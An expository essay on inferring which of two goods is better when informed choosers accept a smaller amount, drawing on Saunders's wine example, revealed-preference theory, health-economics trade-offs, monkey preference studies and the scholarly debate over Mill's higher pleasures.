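# Inferring which of two goods is better when informed people choose the smaller amount

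## The basic inference and where it comes from

When someone who knows two goods well chooses a small amount of one over a large amount of the other, that is a reason to think the first good is better. Philosophers have used this reasoning to rank pleasures since the nineteenth century. Economists have a related theory of what purchases reveal about preferences, and computer scientists have built methods for inferring what people want from how they act.

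The philosopher Ben Saunders (2016) gives a simplified version of the inference in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*. Suppose that he likes wine and, other things being equal, prefers more of it to less. If he is offered 125 ml or 250 ml of the same wine, he will always take the 250 ml. Now suppose he is offered 125 ml of wine X or 250 ml of wine Y, and he takes X. The amount can't explain this choice, because it was a reason to take Y. So he must prefer X to Y for some other reason, and by enough to outweigh getting half as much.

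The inference uses one more glass, a hypothetical 125 ml of Y. The drinker would prefer 250 ml of Y to this glass, since he prefers more of the same wine to less. But he has just chosen the small glass of X over the 250 ml of Y, so he should also prefer it to the small glass of Y. Those two glasses hold the same amount, so the difference must lie in the wine. This assumes, roughly, that his preferences are consistent, and a formal proof has to make that assumption precise.

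The person who takes the glass is the *chooser*. The person who sees the choice and tries to infer which wine is better is the *observer*.

### Quantity and quality

*Quantity* is the amount of a good on offer, in a unit that applies to both goods. Wine can be measured in millilitres, but for other goods a suitable unit can be hard to find, as a second example from Saunders shows. A committee is ranking the publication records of two philosophers, Alpha with twelve papers and Beta with eight. The dean, who is not a philosopher, concludes that Alpha has the better record. The dean then notices that some of Alpha's papers are very short and Beta's are much longer, and proposes counting pages or words instead. Saunders says he isn't sure how to compare four papers of 3,000 words with one of 12,000.

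To make the inference, the observer has to know which option is smaller, and that can depend on the unit. If Alpha has more papers and Beta has more words, a committee that picks Beta has chosen the smaller record by papers but the larger by words. The observer can conclude nothing from the choice until someone settles which unit to use.

The dean also makes a more basic mistake by overlooking *quality*, which is whatever makes one good worth more than the same quantity of another. Papers, pages and words all measure volume, but the committee mostly cares whether the work is original, interesting and rigorous. Numerical scores for originality and rigour would still measure quality. Saunders similarly points out that a person who prefers a Toyota to a Hyundai doesn't think the Toyota is a larger quantity of car.

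Saunders's earlier article, *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), treats "quality" as shorthand for other properties. To call a wine higher in quality is to say that it has properties that would make us prefer it, even in smaller amounts. Quality is not a further property alongside these. When an observer infers that X is higher in quality because someone chose it over a larger amount of Y, the observer is also predicting that this person, if later offered equal glasses of X and Y, will take X. That prediction could turn out false, so the inference is not merely true by definition, though it can look that way if "higher quality" means "has whatever makes people accept less of it".

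### What the chooser has to be like

The argument assumes that the chooser wants more wine rather than less. This assumption is usually called *monotonicity*, meaning that more of a good is better than less, other things equal. Real people often violate it, as Saunders grants, but he replies that this shows only that they care about other things besides wine. In his 2010 article, he avoids the problem by inventing a "Bacchant", who cares about nothing but wine, not even the pleasure of drinking it, and so isn't put off by the prospect of a hangover.

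Real people aren't Bacchants, so an observer can't simply assume monotonicity. A guest who has to drive home, for example, may want only 125 ml of wine, so she might take the small glass of X even if she thinks Y is better. The observer has to rule out this and many similar reasons for taking the smaller amount, or at least judge them unlikely.

The inference also requires an *informed chooser*, someone who knows both goods well enough for the choice to reflect what they are like. If the drinker had never tasted Y, he might take the small glass of X because he expected X to be better, or just because he didn't want to risk an unfamiliar wine. In either case, his choice would be weak evidence about which wine is better.

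### Why the larger glass settles less

If the chooser in the original case instead takes the 250 ml of Y, the observer can't tell from that choice whether Y is the better wine. It may be. The two may be equally good, in which case the chooser takes Y because there is more of it. Or X may be better, even in the chooser's opinion, but not by enough to be worth giving up half the drink.

When an informed chooser takes a smaller amount of one good over a larger amount of another, an observer learns that the first good is better to that chooser. The observer can't tell which good is better if the chooser takes the larger amount, because either quality or quantity could explain the choice.

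Saunders gives an extreme example of the open kind, a choice between a thimbleful of good wine and a whole bottle of wine that is only slightly worse. Most people would take the bottle. An observer who concluded that the bottle held the better wine would be wrong, and the chooser could tell them so.

The publication example has a version of this too. Edmund Gettier wrote a short, influential paper in 1963 on whether knowledge is justified true belief, and published nothing else of note. A committee might reasonably prefer a more productive philosopher, even if its members agreed that none of that philosopher's papers was as good as Gettier's. But Saunders thinks it reasonable to prefer Gettier to someone whose papers are all at the level of an average undergraduate, however many that person has written. An observer who saw the committee choose Gettier over such a rival, and who knew that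 it valued output, could infer that its members thought Gettier's work was better.

Choosing the larger glass shows that this person doesn't find X enough better than Y to make up for the missing 125 ml. It doesn't show whether they find X better at all. Sales figures are easy to misread in this way. If a restaurant offers a large carafe of house wine or a small glass of finer wine for the same price, and nearly everyone orders the carafe, all of those customers may still think the finer wine is better.

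### Mill and Schmidt-Petri

The inference became famous in an argument about pleasure. John Stuart Mill was the leading nineteenth-century defender of utilitarianism, the view that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness. He defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain in *Utilitarianism*, which first appeared in 1861 as a series of articles in *Fraser's Magazine* (Gibbs 1986, *Higher and Lower Pleasures*). Critics had complained that a morality built on pleasure was fit only for pigs. Jeremy Bentham, whose utilitarian tradition Mill grew up in, had made this complaint harder to answer by valuing pleasures by their amount alone. He held that the children's game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

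Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, answers that people consider quality as well as quantity when they judge everything else, so it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he turns to people who know both. If they prefer one so strongly that they "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" that they are capable of having, Mill says we are justified in crediting the preferred pleasure with a superior quality. His "competent judge" is the informed chooser of the wine case. A fool or a pig may disagree with Socrates about which life is better, but on Mill's account that is because they know only their own side of the question.

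In *Mill on Quality and Quantity*, Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2003) reads Mill as saying that if people will choose one pleasure over another that they could have had in larger quantity, we are justified in saying that the chosen pleasure is of higher quality. Schmidt-Petri calls that assertion "unproblematic". Many readers have instead taken Mill to say that people always choose, or always ought to choose, the higher-quality pleasure, whatever the amounts. Schmidt-Petri argues that this reverses Mill's inference. Other scholars reject his reading, including Jonathan Riley (2008), who holds in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?* that superiority in quality is infinite superiority.

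Schmidt-Petri reads Mill as making the wine inference about pleasure. If people choose a smaller amount of one pleasure over a larger amount of another, an observer may infer that they think the first is better. But people who think a pleasure better won't necessarily choose less of it, as the thimble and the bottle show. Mill's sentence describes a far stronger preference than the wine case needs. His judges would refuse any amount of the other pleasure that they are capable of enjoying, while the wine drinker has turned down one glass that was twice the size.

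The logic seems "unproblematic", but applying it to pleasures is less obviously so. As Saunders points out, we can see the quantity of wine, so when someone takes less of one wine, we must suppose that she thinks it better. With other people's pleasures, we can see only how long they last. The quantity of pleasure also depends on its intensity, which we can't see. If someone chooses one hour of poetry over three hours of pushpin, the hour of poetry may still contain more pleasure. In that case she has taken the larger amount, and her choice leaves open whether she thinks poetry is the better pleasure.

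### Three questions about "better"

An observer who sees someone choose the small glass might want to know which wine that person prefers, which wine informed people in general prefer, or which wine is in fact better. Because "better" can refer to all three, it is easy to move from one to the next without giving the separate argument that each step needs.

The wine case directly supports a conclusion about this chooser's preference. Even that depends on treating the choice as a fair expression of the preference, and Saunders warns against assuming so from a single act. People sometimes choose poetry over pushpin and sometimes the reverse, so if every choice proved that the chosen pleasure was higher, each would be higher than the other. He therefore separates Mill's test from what economists call revealed preference, a preference attributed to someone because they took one option when they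 could have taken another. Mill asks for a "decided preference", which is more like a settled judgement. He also allows that people often take the nearer good from weakness of character while knowing that it is less valuable. A single choice of wine is still decent evidence of what a person prefers, provided the circumstances were not unusual.

Informed people in general may not share this chooser's taste. Someone who takes the small glass of a bone-dry white may have an unusual liking for dry wine, so the observer needs either more choosers or a reason to think this one is typical. Mill asks for the preference of "all or almost all" who have experience of both pleasures, and he accepts the majority where they disagree.

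The inference has a further gap if the observer wants advice for someone who isn't informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* raises a similar doubt about pleasure, saying it is not clear that we can infer what is more pleasurable for an ordinary person from what is more pleasurable for a competent judge. A beginner who buys X because ten sommeliers took the small glass may not be able to taste what they were paying attention to.

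On one view, a wine is better because informed people prefer it, so their preference settles the question. On another view, their preference is evidence that the wine was already better. Saunders reads Mill in the second way and compares the judges to a jury, which tries to identify a right answer that does not depend on its verdict. Even a majority of competent judges could therefore be mistaken. On this reading, when Mill says that there can be no appeal from them, he means only that there is no higher court.

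*J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* (Beaumont 2021) distinguishes the conditions under which one pleasure is of higher quality than another from the conditions under which someone is justified in believing that it is. The distinction is useful beyond Mill, because an observer who reasons from the small glass is seeking a justified belief about quality. If informed preference is only evidence of quality, that belief can be justified and still be false.

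This may not trouble many people in the case of wine, since many would accept that a good wine is just one that pleases people who know wine. The same view is harder to accept about a person's own good. Saunders remarks that he can be mistaken about what is better for him, though not about what he likes. Experienced smokers could all prefer one tobacco to another, so strongly that they would choose half as much of it, and still be wrong about which does them less harm.

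## What the choice proves, step by step

Let A and B be two goods that share a unit, and let b be a larger amount than a. The chooser takes a of A, although b of B was also on offer. The reasoning from the wine example then runs:

1. To the chooser, a of A is at least as good as b of B, since the chooser took it.
2. To the chooser, b of B is better than a of B, since more of a good is better than less (monotonicity).
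3. Therefore, to the chooser, a of A is better than a of B.

The move to line 3 uses *transitivity*: if x is at least as good as y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z. This makes precise the earlier assumption that the drinker's preferences are consistent.

If more of A is also better than less of A, the ranking holds at every amount from a to b. For example, someone who takes 125 ml of X over 250 ml of Y must also prefer X when both glasses hold 200 ml. For this person, 200 ml of X is better than 125 ml of X, which is at least as good as 250 ml of Y, which is better than 200 ml of Y. The argument does not rank the goods at amounts outside that range.

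### What fails without each premise

Line 1 assumes that people don't take what they like less. Eric Danan makes this assumption explicit in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (2006). He distinguishes what a person would select from what the person likes, and requires only that someone who likes one option strictly more will select it. He mentions addiction as a possible exception. If a smoker takes a cigarette while liking the alternative more, line 1 is false and we can't infer anything from the choice. Line 1 can also fail when people choose by mistake or for reasons unrelated to quality.

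Monotonicity matters only for B, and only between the two amounts on offer. A drinker who would hate two litres of Y still satisfies it, as long as 250 ml of Y is better than 125 ml. But it can fail when the good is something people merely put up with. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about imagined lives that differed in length and health. Almost half preferred a short spell in very poor health to immediate death, but also preferred it to a longer spell, a pattern health economists call "maximal endurable time". The point at which more time became worse ranged from three months to two years. If one of these people chooses three months in condition A over three years in condition B, B may well be the milder condition, and the person may be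 avoiding the extra time in it.

A milder failure occurs when the extra amount does no harm but adds nothing. A guest who can leave half the wine in the glass loses nothing by taking 250 ml of Y, but may gain nothing either. The observer can then conclude only that X is at least as good as Y.

Without transitivity, preferences can run in a circle. A drinker might pick the more refined wine when the glasses differ in size, and the cheaper wine when they are the same size. This person takes a small glass of refined X over a large glass of cheap Y, and a large glass of Y over a small one. But they take a small glass of Y over a small glass of X, so the observer's prediction is wrong. The rule is odd, but people do attend to different things depending on how the options are laid out. Peasgood and colleagues found that when both lives in a question shared a health problem, participants sometimes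 ignored it, even though the longer life contained more of it.

### Why not offer equal glasses?

A choice between 125 ml of each wine wouldn't prove that the drinker prefers the one they take, because someone who finds the two equally good still has to take one. Danan calls this "indifferent selection", and an observer can easily mistake it for a preference.

Repeating the offer doesn't help if the drinker breaks ties by habit. Danan describes an agent who always picks the bundle with the larger total quantity of two goods and, when the totals are equal, the bundle with more of good 1. Three different preferences could produce these same choices. The agent may prefer more of good 1 when the totals are equal, may care only about the total and use good 1 to settle ties, or may be indifferent among all the bundles and use the whole rule to settle ties.

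In another of Danan's examples, a planner has to pick one of two policies for two people. One person strictly prefers the first policy. The other is indifferent but happened to select the second. A planner who mistakes both selections for strict preferences sees a conflict of interests, and may not pick the first policy even though it would benefit one person without making the other worse off.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a way to tell indifference from strict preference. The observer adds a small sum of money to the option the chooser didn't take. Any bonus should switch the choice if the chooser was indifferent, but a small enough bonus won't switch it if the chooser had a strict preference. Danan proves that an observer can recover preferences uniquely from choices of this kind, provided people always choose what they strictly prefer, small changes in an option don't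 make its value jump, and every option has a slightly better one close to it.

In the wine case, the extra 125 ml of Y serves the same purpose as Savage's bonus. If the drinker had been indifferent between equal glasses, the extra wine would have been a reason to take Y. The drinker could still find the two glasses actually on offer, 125 ml of X and 250 ml of Y, exactly as good as each other and take X on a whim. Even then, 250 ml of Y is better than 125 ml of Y, so X must be better than Y at 125 ml. Line 1 therefore needs to say only "at least as good".

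In theory, one extra drop of Y would be enough. William Stanley Jevons held in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that a penny's difference in price is a valid ground for choosing between identical goods worth a thousand pounds. Real drinkers may not notice a drop, and a bonus that nobody notices can't break a tie. But a very large bonus makes the test hard to pass, as with the thimble and the bottle. An observer who only wants a ranking should therefore make the larger glass noticeably larger, but not by much. Bigger differences help show how much better X is.

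### Bounds on the exchange rate

The *exchange rate* is the number of units of B that are worth one unit of A to the chooser. If value is proportional to quantity, so that two units of a good are worth twice as much as one, each choice puts a bound on this rate. A chooser who takes 1 A over 2 B has a rate above 2, or exactly 2 if the options were tied, so the rate is at least 2. A chooser who takes 5 B over 1 A has a rate of at most 5. In general, a choice between a units of A and b units of B shows either that the rate is at least b/a or that it is at most b/a.

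A is the better good if one unit of A is worth more than one unit of B, meaning the rate is above 1. Choosing 1 A over 2 B shows that the rate is above 2, so A is better. Choosing 5 B over 1 A shows only that the rate is below 5, so it could be 4, which would make A better, or one half, which would make B better. If the same person makes both choices, the rate is between 2 and 5, and offering them 1 A or 3 B would narrow the range further.

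Health economists use this method to measure how much illness reduces the value of a year of life. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) reviews a technique in which people imagine living for some number of years in imperfect health, and researchers look for the number of years in full health that would be equally good. Dividing the healthy years by the unhealthy years gives the value of the condition, on a scale where full health is 1. *Health-related quality of life associated with daytime and nocturnal hypoglycaemic events* applies this to low blood sugar. Respondents might choose between 27 years in full health and 30 years with diabetes and a mild daytime episode of low blood sugar once a month. Someone who takes the 27 years values the condition at less than 27/30, or 0.9, which means a healthy year is worth more to them than 1.11 years with the condition.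 Someone who takes the 30 years values it at more than 0.9. Almost everyone already knows that the healthy year is better, so researchers use the survey to estimate how much better.

The same approach works with animals, which can't report how much they like something. In *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans*, Huang and Grabenhorst (2025) describe experiments in which three macaques chose between milkshakes that varied in fat, sugar and amount. The monkeys accepted a low-fat, low-sugar shake only when there was enough of it. For one monkey, the high-fat shake was worth 1.5 times as much as the low-fat, low-sugar one, and the high-sugar shake 3.1 times as much. These ratios differed between monkeys, but each monkey's own ratios were stable over periods of up to two years. The original report, *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities*,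 also shows that, compared with always taking the larger amount, one monkey gave up 8% of the liquid on offer to get 33% more fat, and 26% to get 45% more sugar.

Proportional value is a strong assumption, and health research gives reasons to doubt it. It implies that someone who would swap 15 years in poor health for 9 in full health would also swap 30 for 18. Attema and colleagues report that values often change with the length of time in the question, though studies disagree about the direction. Some of the people Peasgood and colleagues interviewed saw little difference between 15 years and 18 because both were far off.

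People may also score health and length of life separately and add the two scores. Peasgood and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of survey data in which adding described most respondents better than multiplying did. Suppose someone finds 27 healthy years as good as 30 years with a condition. If they multiply the scores and value is proportional to time, they should also accept 9 healthy years in place of 10 with the condition. If they add the scores and each year counts the same, good health is worth three years to them whatever the total, so they would accept 7 healthy years in place of 10. An exchange rate from one pair of amounts may therefore be wrong for another pair.

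### When the ranking changes with the amount

The ranking can also change. Suppose q units of A are worth 10(1 − e^(−q)) to the chooser, where e is about 2.718, and q units of B are worth 2q. The value of A rises quickly and then levels off just below 10. Each unit of B adds 2, however many the chooser has.

| Units of each good | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 4 |
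| 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 10 | just under 10 | 20 |

This chooser takes one A (worth 6.3) over two B (worth 4). The observer correctly infers that one A is better than one B, and two A better than two B. But ten B are worth 20 and ten A just under 10, so B is better at ten units. The ranking reverses at a little under five units. The premises still hold, because more of either good is always better and the preferences are transitive. The observer makes a mistake only by concluding that A is better at every amount.

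Levelling off doesn't undermine the inference if the value of both goods levels off in the same way. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences implicit in language models' choices, estimates exchange rates between goods such as lives in different countries. For each good, it fits a curve on which value rises with the logarithm of the amount rather than in proportion to it, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much value as going from 10 to 100. If the curves for two goods are equally steep, their exchange rate is the same at every amount, even though each extra unit of either good is worth less than the last.

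If one curve is steeper, the rate depends on the amount. Suppose the curve for X is twice as steep as the curve for Y, and one X is worth half a Y. Then ten X are worth fifty Y, so X is worse than Y at one unit but better at ten. An observer who wants a general ranking therefore needs choices at several scales.

### Water, diamonds and what the chooser already has

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys hardly anything, while a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal. The usual textbook answer, which Kwok Ping Tsang sets out in *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond “Paradox”* (2021), is that we have so much water that one more unit is worth little to us, and so few diamonds that one more is worth a lot.

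Jevons called the value of the whole supply its "total utility", and the value of the last or next small addition its "final degree of utility", which economists now call *marginal utility*. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive. Several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, but after that more water hardly matters, and eventually it does harm. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, Jevons reckons that people in a modern town are satisfied with about twenty-five gallons a day each. He makes the same point about food by dividing a day's meals into ten equal parts. Losing one part would hardly bother a person, but each further loss would be worse than the one before, until they were close to starving.

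Suppose someone with running water at home takes a diamond over a barrel of water. The observer can infer that this person values one diamond more than one more barrel of water, but not that they value diamonds more than water as a whole, because they would keep the water if they had to give up all of one or the other.

The derivation still works for people who already own some of the goods, but "a of A" then has to mean "a units of A added to what the chooser already has". This can make the same person's choices point in opposite directions. If the values of A and B add up, the chooser from the table takes one A over two B when starting with nothing. Starting with two units of A, the same person takes one B over two more A, because the extra A would add only 1.2 and the B would add 2. Both times an informed chooser takes the smaller amount, so an observer who didn't know what the chooser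 already had would conclude that A is better in the first case and B in the second.

What the chooser has just consumed matters in the same way. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of monkeys choosing between combinations of drinks, found that most of the other drinks lost value relative to blackcurrant juice as the animals drank more. Jevons thought that desires for food and water can be satisfied, while desires for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity" are almost unlimited. If he was right, a scholar might choose one loaf over five books when hungry, but one book over five loaves after dinner.

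The ratio at which people trade also reflects how much they value the last units they trade. In Jevons's example, one party has corn, the other has beef, and they trade at ten pounds of corn to one of beef. They keep trading until, for each of them, another ten pounds of corn would be worth as much as another pound of beef. That ratio doesn't show what either would give up to avoid having no corn at all.

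### Which amount is the larger one?

Tsang also describes a blunter reply, that Smith's comparison is meaningless without units. A bottle of water is worth less than a diamond, but a reservoir may be worth more.

The derivation works in any unit that applies to both goods, as long as more of B in that unit is better, but the conclusion holds only in that unit. Suppose someone takes 50 g of chocolate over 150 g of apple. They took the smaller amount by weight, so chocolate is better to them gram for gram. But the chocolate has about 270 calories and the apple about 80, so they took the larger amount by calories. They might still prefer apple calorie for calorie, without contradiction.

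This problem doesn't affect one of Huang and Grabenhorst's milkshake comparisons. The high-fat and high-sugar shakes had the same calories, so the monkeys' preference for sugar over fat holds both by volume and by energy. The plain shake had less fat or sugar than either, and fewer calories. The rates of 1.5 and 3.1 are therefore by volume, and the extra energy may explain some of the difference from the plain shake.

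Measuring by price instead of quantity can also reverse which option counts as larger. If wine X costs £40 a bottle and wine Y costs £10, a guest who isn't paying and chooses one bottle of X over two of Y takes less wine, but wine worth twice as much. The choice is good evidence that the guest thinks X is better per bottle, but no evidence that X is better per pound spent, which is what someone with £40 to spend would want to know.

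With experiences, the most likely confusion is between time and intensity, as with poetry and pushpin. Saunders discusses a thought experiment in which an angel offers someone either the life of the composer Haydn, which lasts 77 years, or the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasures but lasts as long as the person likes. He pictures pleasure as wine that pours quickly into Haydn's glass and drips slowly into the oyster's. If Haydn's pleasure flows a hundred times as fast, his 77 years contain as much pleasure as 7,700 years of the oyster's life. Someone who chooses Haydn's life over 1,000 years as an oyster has therefore chosen the smaller amount of time but the larger amount of pleasure.

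Some goods share no natural unit. A person might take one concert over three bottles of wine, and five bottles over one concert. This puts the exchange rate between three and five bottles per concert, but it can't show whether music is better than wine, because the numbers depend on how we measure the wine. The bounds become 18 and 30 if we count glasses, at six to a bottle, and both fall below 1 if we count cases of twelve bottles. If an observer measured both goods in hours, choosing a concert over a longer period of drinking would support ranking music above wine by the hour. Without some such unit, there is no "same amount" of wine and music at which to compare them.

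## Mill's test of higher pleasures

Mill's readers still disagree about what he inferred from competent judges' refusal to give up one pleasure for any quantity of another. The disputed passage is three sentences long, and Beaumont treats each sentence as a separate part, labelled A, B and C.

In part A, Mill considers what a difference of quality in pleasures means, or what makes one pleasure more valuable than another "except its being greater in amount", and says "there is but one possible answer". In part B, he says the more desirable of two pleasures is the one to which all or almost all who have experienced both give a "decided preference" that doesn't come from a feeling of moral obligation. In part C, people who know both pleasures prefer one even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of. Mill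 says we are then justified in considering it so superior in quality that quantity is "of small account".

Mill promises one answer in part A and then seems to give two. Part B requires only a preference, while part C requires people to refuse to give up the preferred pleasure for any quantity of the other. Someone who chooses an hour of poetry over two equally intense hours of pushpin has the preference described in part B, but that preference is far weaker than the refusal in part C.

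Mill had written a shorter version in his diary in 1854. He wrote that the quality of happiness matters as well as the quantity, that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower", and that the test of quality is the preference of those acquainted with both.

### A settled judgement

Saunders reads Mill's "decided preference" as a settled judgement, not what economists call revealed preference. A competent judge who is tired of poetry may turn to pushpin for an evening without changing her mind about which is better. To be competent, she also needs plenty of experience of both.

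Mill's explanation of the refusal fits this reading. He thinks people refuse largely because of a "sense of dignity", which is so strong in some people that they could only momentarily want anything that conflicts with it. As Saunders puts it, we may give in to a base pleasure and still, on reflection, consider it beneath us.

Asking for a judgement also helps because an observer can't see how intense someone else's pleasures are, while the person who feels them is better placed to compare them. Mill points out that we rely on experienced judges even for quantity, since only someone who has felt two pains can tell us which is sharper. Saunders suggests that each person may be an infallible judge of how intense their own pleasures are but still make mistakes about their quality. If so, a judge could report that pushpin gives her more pleasure but that she would still rather have the poetry.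 An observer could not learn this by watching her, but he has to rely on her word and on her ability to tell a better pleasure from a stronger one.

### Equal amounts or any amount?

In *Mill on Quality and Quantity*, Schmidt-Petri reads Mill's test as a one-way conditional. On this reading, people who choose less of one pleasure over more of another show that they think the first is higher in quality, but they won't always choose the higher pleasure.

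Beaumont reports that Schmidt-Petri and several others think meeting the condition in part B is enough to make a pleasure higher, and that part C describes a pleasure of much higher quality. Riley and others think a higher pleasure must also meet the condition in part C. Riley argues that people can find a pleasure more desirable simply because there is more of it, so the preference in part B can't by itself show a difference in quality.

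Dale Miller, another Mill scholar, replies that Mill may have meant the comparison in part B to be between equal amounts, since part A asks what makes a pleasure more valuable apart from its being greater in amount. If the amounts are equal, only quality can explain the preference. A single choice between equal glasses of wine couldn't prove a preference, because the drinker might have been breaking a tie. Mill's test avoids this problem because it requires a decided preference, which someone who finds two pleasures equally good doesn't have.

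On each reading, Beaumont separates what makes a pleasure higher from what justifies believing that it is. If part B is enough, a pleasure is higher when a given quantity of it is more valuable, as pleasure, than the same quantity of the other. We are justified in believing this when all or almost all competent judges prefer it at equal quantities. If part C is needed too, a pleasure is higher when any quantity of it, however small, is more valuable than any quantity of the other that the judges are capable of. We are justified in believing this when all or almost all of them prefer any quantity of it to any such quantity of the other.

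On the weaker reading of Mill's test, poetry is a higher pleasure than pushpin if nearly all competent judges prefer it hour for hour. An observer can infer that preference if the judges choose one hour of poetry over two equally intense hours of pushpin. On the stronger reading, the observer would also have to know whether they would still choose the hour of poetry over any number of hours of pushpin.

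### "One possible answer"

Mill says that if informed people would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another, the first is higher. Schmidt-Petri has called it "a mistake in propositional logic" to reverse this conditional and infer that people would not give up a higher pleasure for any quantity of a lower one. There may be higher pleasures that they would give up.

Beaumont agrees that the conditional can't be reversed on its own, but thinks part A supplies what is missing. If only one condition could make a pleasure higher, every higher pleasure must meet it, just as anyone inside a room with only one entrance must have come in that way. Mill knew this form of argument, since he says in his *System of Logic* that we can infer the cause from the effect when the effect has only one possible cause.

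Beaumont makes a similar argument about justification. Mill says there can be no appeal from the verdict of the competent judges, so a belief that contradicts it can't be justified. Someone who prefers pushpin may go on preferring it, but can't treat this preference as a reason to believe that pushpin is the higher pleasure. Since the judges can be wrong, such a person might hold a true belief that Mill would call unjustified.

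The argument from "one possible answer" doesn't show which condition Mill had in mind. If the condition is a preference at equal amounts, hardly anyone would deny that it is necessary, because a pleasure no better than another in equal amounts is not higher in quality. The argument has striking results only if the condition is the one in part C. Mill may also have used "one possible answer" more loosely, to mean that we have to ask people who know both pleasures, however strong their preference is.

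Beaumont therefore argues separately that part C belongs to the condition. He points out that Mill once criticised Bentham for refusing to slightly overstate a point and then correct it, as ordinary writers do to help the reader. Part B could be such an overstatement and part C its correction. The diary entry gives the comparison of amounts before the test, so Beaumont thinks we can't treat part B as the whole condition just because it comes first in *Utilitarianism*. He also notes that Mill sets no limit in the diary on how much less of the higher kind is preferable to how much more of the lower.

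The point about the missing limit is weaker than it looks, because people say they would rather have a little good wine than a lot of bad wine without meaning that a drop of the good would be better than a cellar of the bad. Beaumont himself allows that the diary may contain only an early form of the view, and that Mill's considered position is the one he published.

### How much is "any quantity"?

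A ranking is *lexical* when one consideration always comes first and another only breaks ties, as in a dictionary, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters match. Saunders gives the example of football league tables, where no goal difference, however large, can make up for being a point behind. One good has *lexical superiority* over another when any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other.

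Riley (2009), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II*, attributes to Mill the view that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if and only if even a bit of it is more pleasant than any finite quantity of the other. Riley calls this "infinite superiority", meaning that the higher pleasure remains more valuable however much of the lower one we add. A reasonable hedonist would therefore never sacrifice a higher pleasure for a lower one. Riley doesn't mean that a bit of the higher pleasure equals an infinite quantity of the lower. Nobody could experience an infinite quantity, and he denies that infinity is a quantity at all.

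For support, Riley cites Mill's later discussion of justice in *Utilitarianism*. Mill writes that feelings connected with justice can become so much more intense than ordinary feelings about utility that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, with an "apparent infinity". Riley concludes that Mill's utilitarianism gives absolute priority to a code of equal rights.

In *On an Interpretation of Mill's Qualitative Utilitarianism*, Schmidt-Petri (2006) puts the quotations Riley uses back into context and concludes that they don't support him. Riley replies in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?* that Schmidt-Petri has misrepresented his view and ignored obvious evidence for it. The remark about justice suggests that Mill thought security, the good that justice protects, outranks ordinary pleasures in roughly the way Riley describes, but it is much weaker evidence that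 he thought the same of every difference in quality.

Part C's wording creates a further difficulty for Riley. Mill's judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure "which their nature is capable of", and humans are not capable of every finite quantity. Beaumont gives the examples of pleasures that last into an afterlife and pleasures so intense that only a superhuman body could feel them. He concludes that the passage by itself supports only a weaker claim, that the smallest quantity of the higher pleasure is worth more than any quantity of the lower that a person could experience in one life. Mill may still have held the lexical view, but the evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere in his writings.

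The two views differ over animals, for example. If the comparison is limited to one lifetime, a human life with the least possible mental pleasure is better than one pig's life with every bodily pleasure. On the lexical view, the human life is also better than any number of such pigs' lives.

If a lifetime limits how much of a pleasure someone can have, finite values can explain why she refuses every quantity of it. Suppose an hour of pushpin is always worth 1, and nobody could play for more than 500,000 hours, which is about 85 years at sixteen hours a day. A judge would choose a pleasure worth 600,000 over any amount of pushpin she could play. But if people lived twice as long, she would choose 700,000 hours of pushpin instead.

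### Trading quality against quantity

Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, disagrees with both Riley and Schmidt-Petri. He argues that pleasure has value for both its quality and its quantity, and that we can trade one against the other, but that quality is not itself an amount of quantity, whether finite or infinite.

In his later article, Saunders accepts Schmidt-Petri's point about the conditional and explains why Mill included it. Critics such as Thomas Carlyle, who mocked utilitarianism as "pig philosophy", might have insisted that no amount of pushpin could equal the pleasure of poetry. Mill could answer, without believing this himself, that a utilitarian can accept it. Mill also speaks elsewhere in the same chapter of measuring quality against quantity, which would make little sense if quality always outweighed quantity.

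Saunders also argues that Mill never divides pleasures into two classes. He compares "higher" to "taller". Chess is higher than draughts, and draughts is higher than pushpin. Poetry may be higher than all three, and philosophy higher still. If each step up were lexical, the ideal life would mean giving up poetry whenever that allowed a little more philosophy. This is hard to believe, and it doesn't fit with Mill's praise of varied ways of living in *On Liberty*.

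Beaumont discusses a similar objection, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A life full of books without dessert seems better than a life full of dessert without books. But a third life, with slightly less reading than the first and as much dessert as the second, seems better than either. If reading were lexically superior to dessert, nobody should give up even that small amount of reading for dessert.

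Beaumont answers that Mill may be ranking whole ways of living, which Mill calls "modes of existence". Most of Mill's famous comparisons are of this kind, such as those between a human being and a pig or between Socrates and a fool. Someone who reads a little less and eats more dessert is still living as an educated human being, so this trade doesn't count against Mill. It is also easier to believe that a short time in a higher mode is worth more than a lifetime in a lower one, because a single moment of human consciousness wouldn't count as living in a mode, which takes at least a day, or perhaps a week or longer.

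Reading Mill as comparing modes of existence makes his view more plausible but his test harder to use. People often choose between pleasures such as books and dessert, but they rarely choose between modes of existence, and nobody has lived both as Socrates and as a pig. Saunders thinks Mill may have been wrong to move from comparing pleasures to comparing modes of existence, partly because someone who refuses to become a fool may just want to keep a variety of pleasures.

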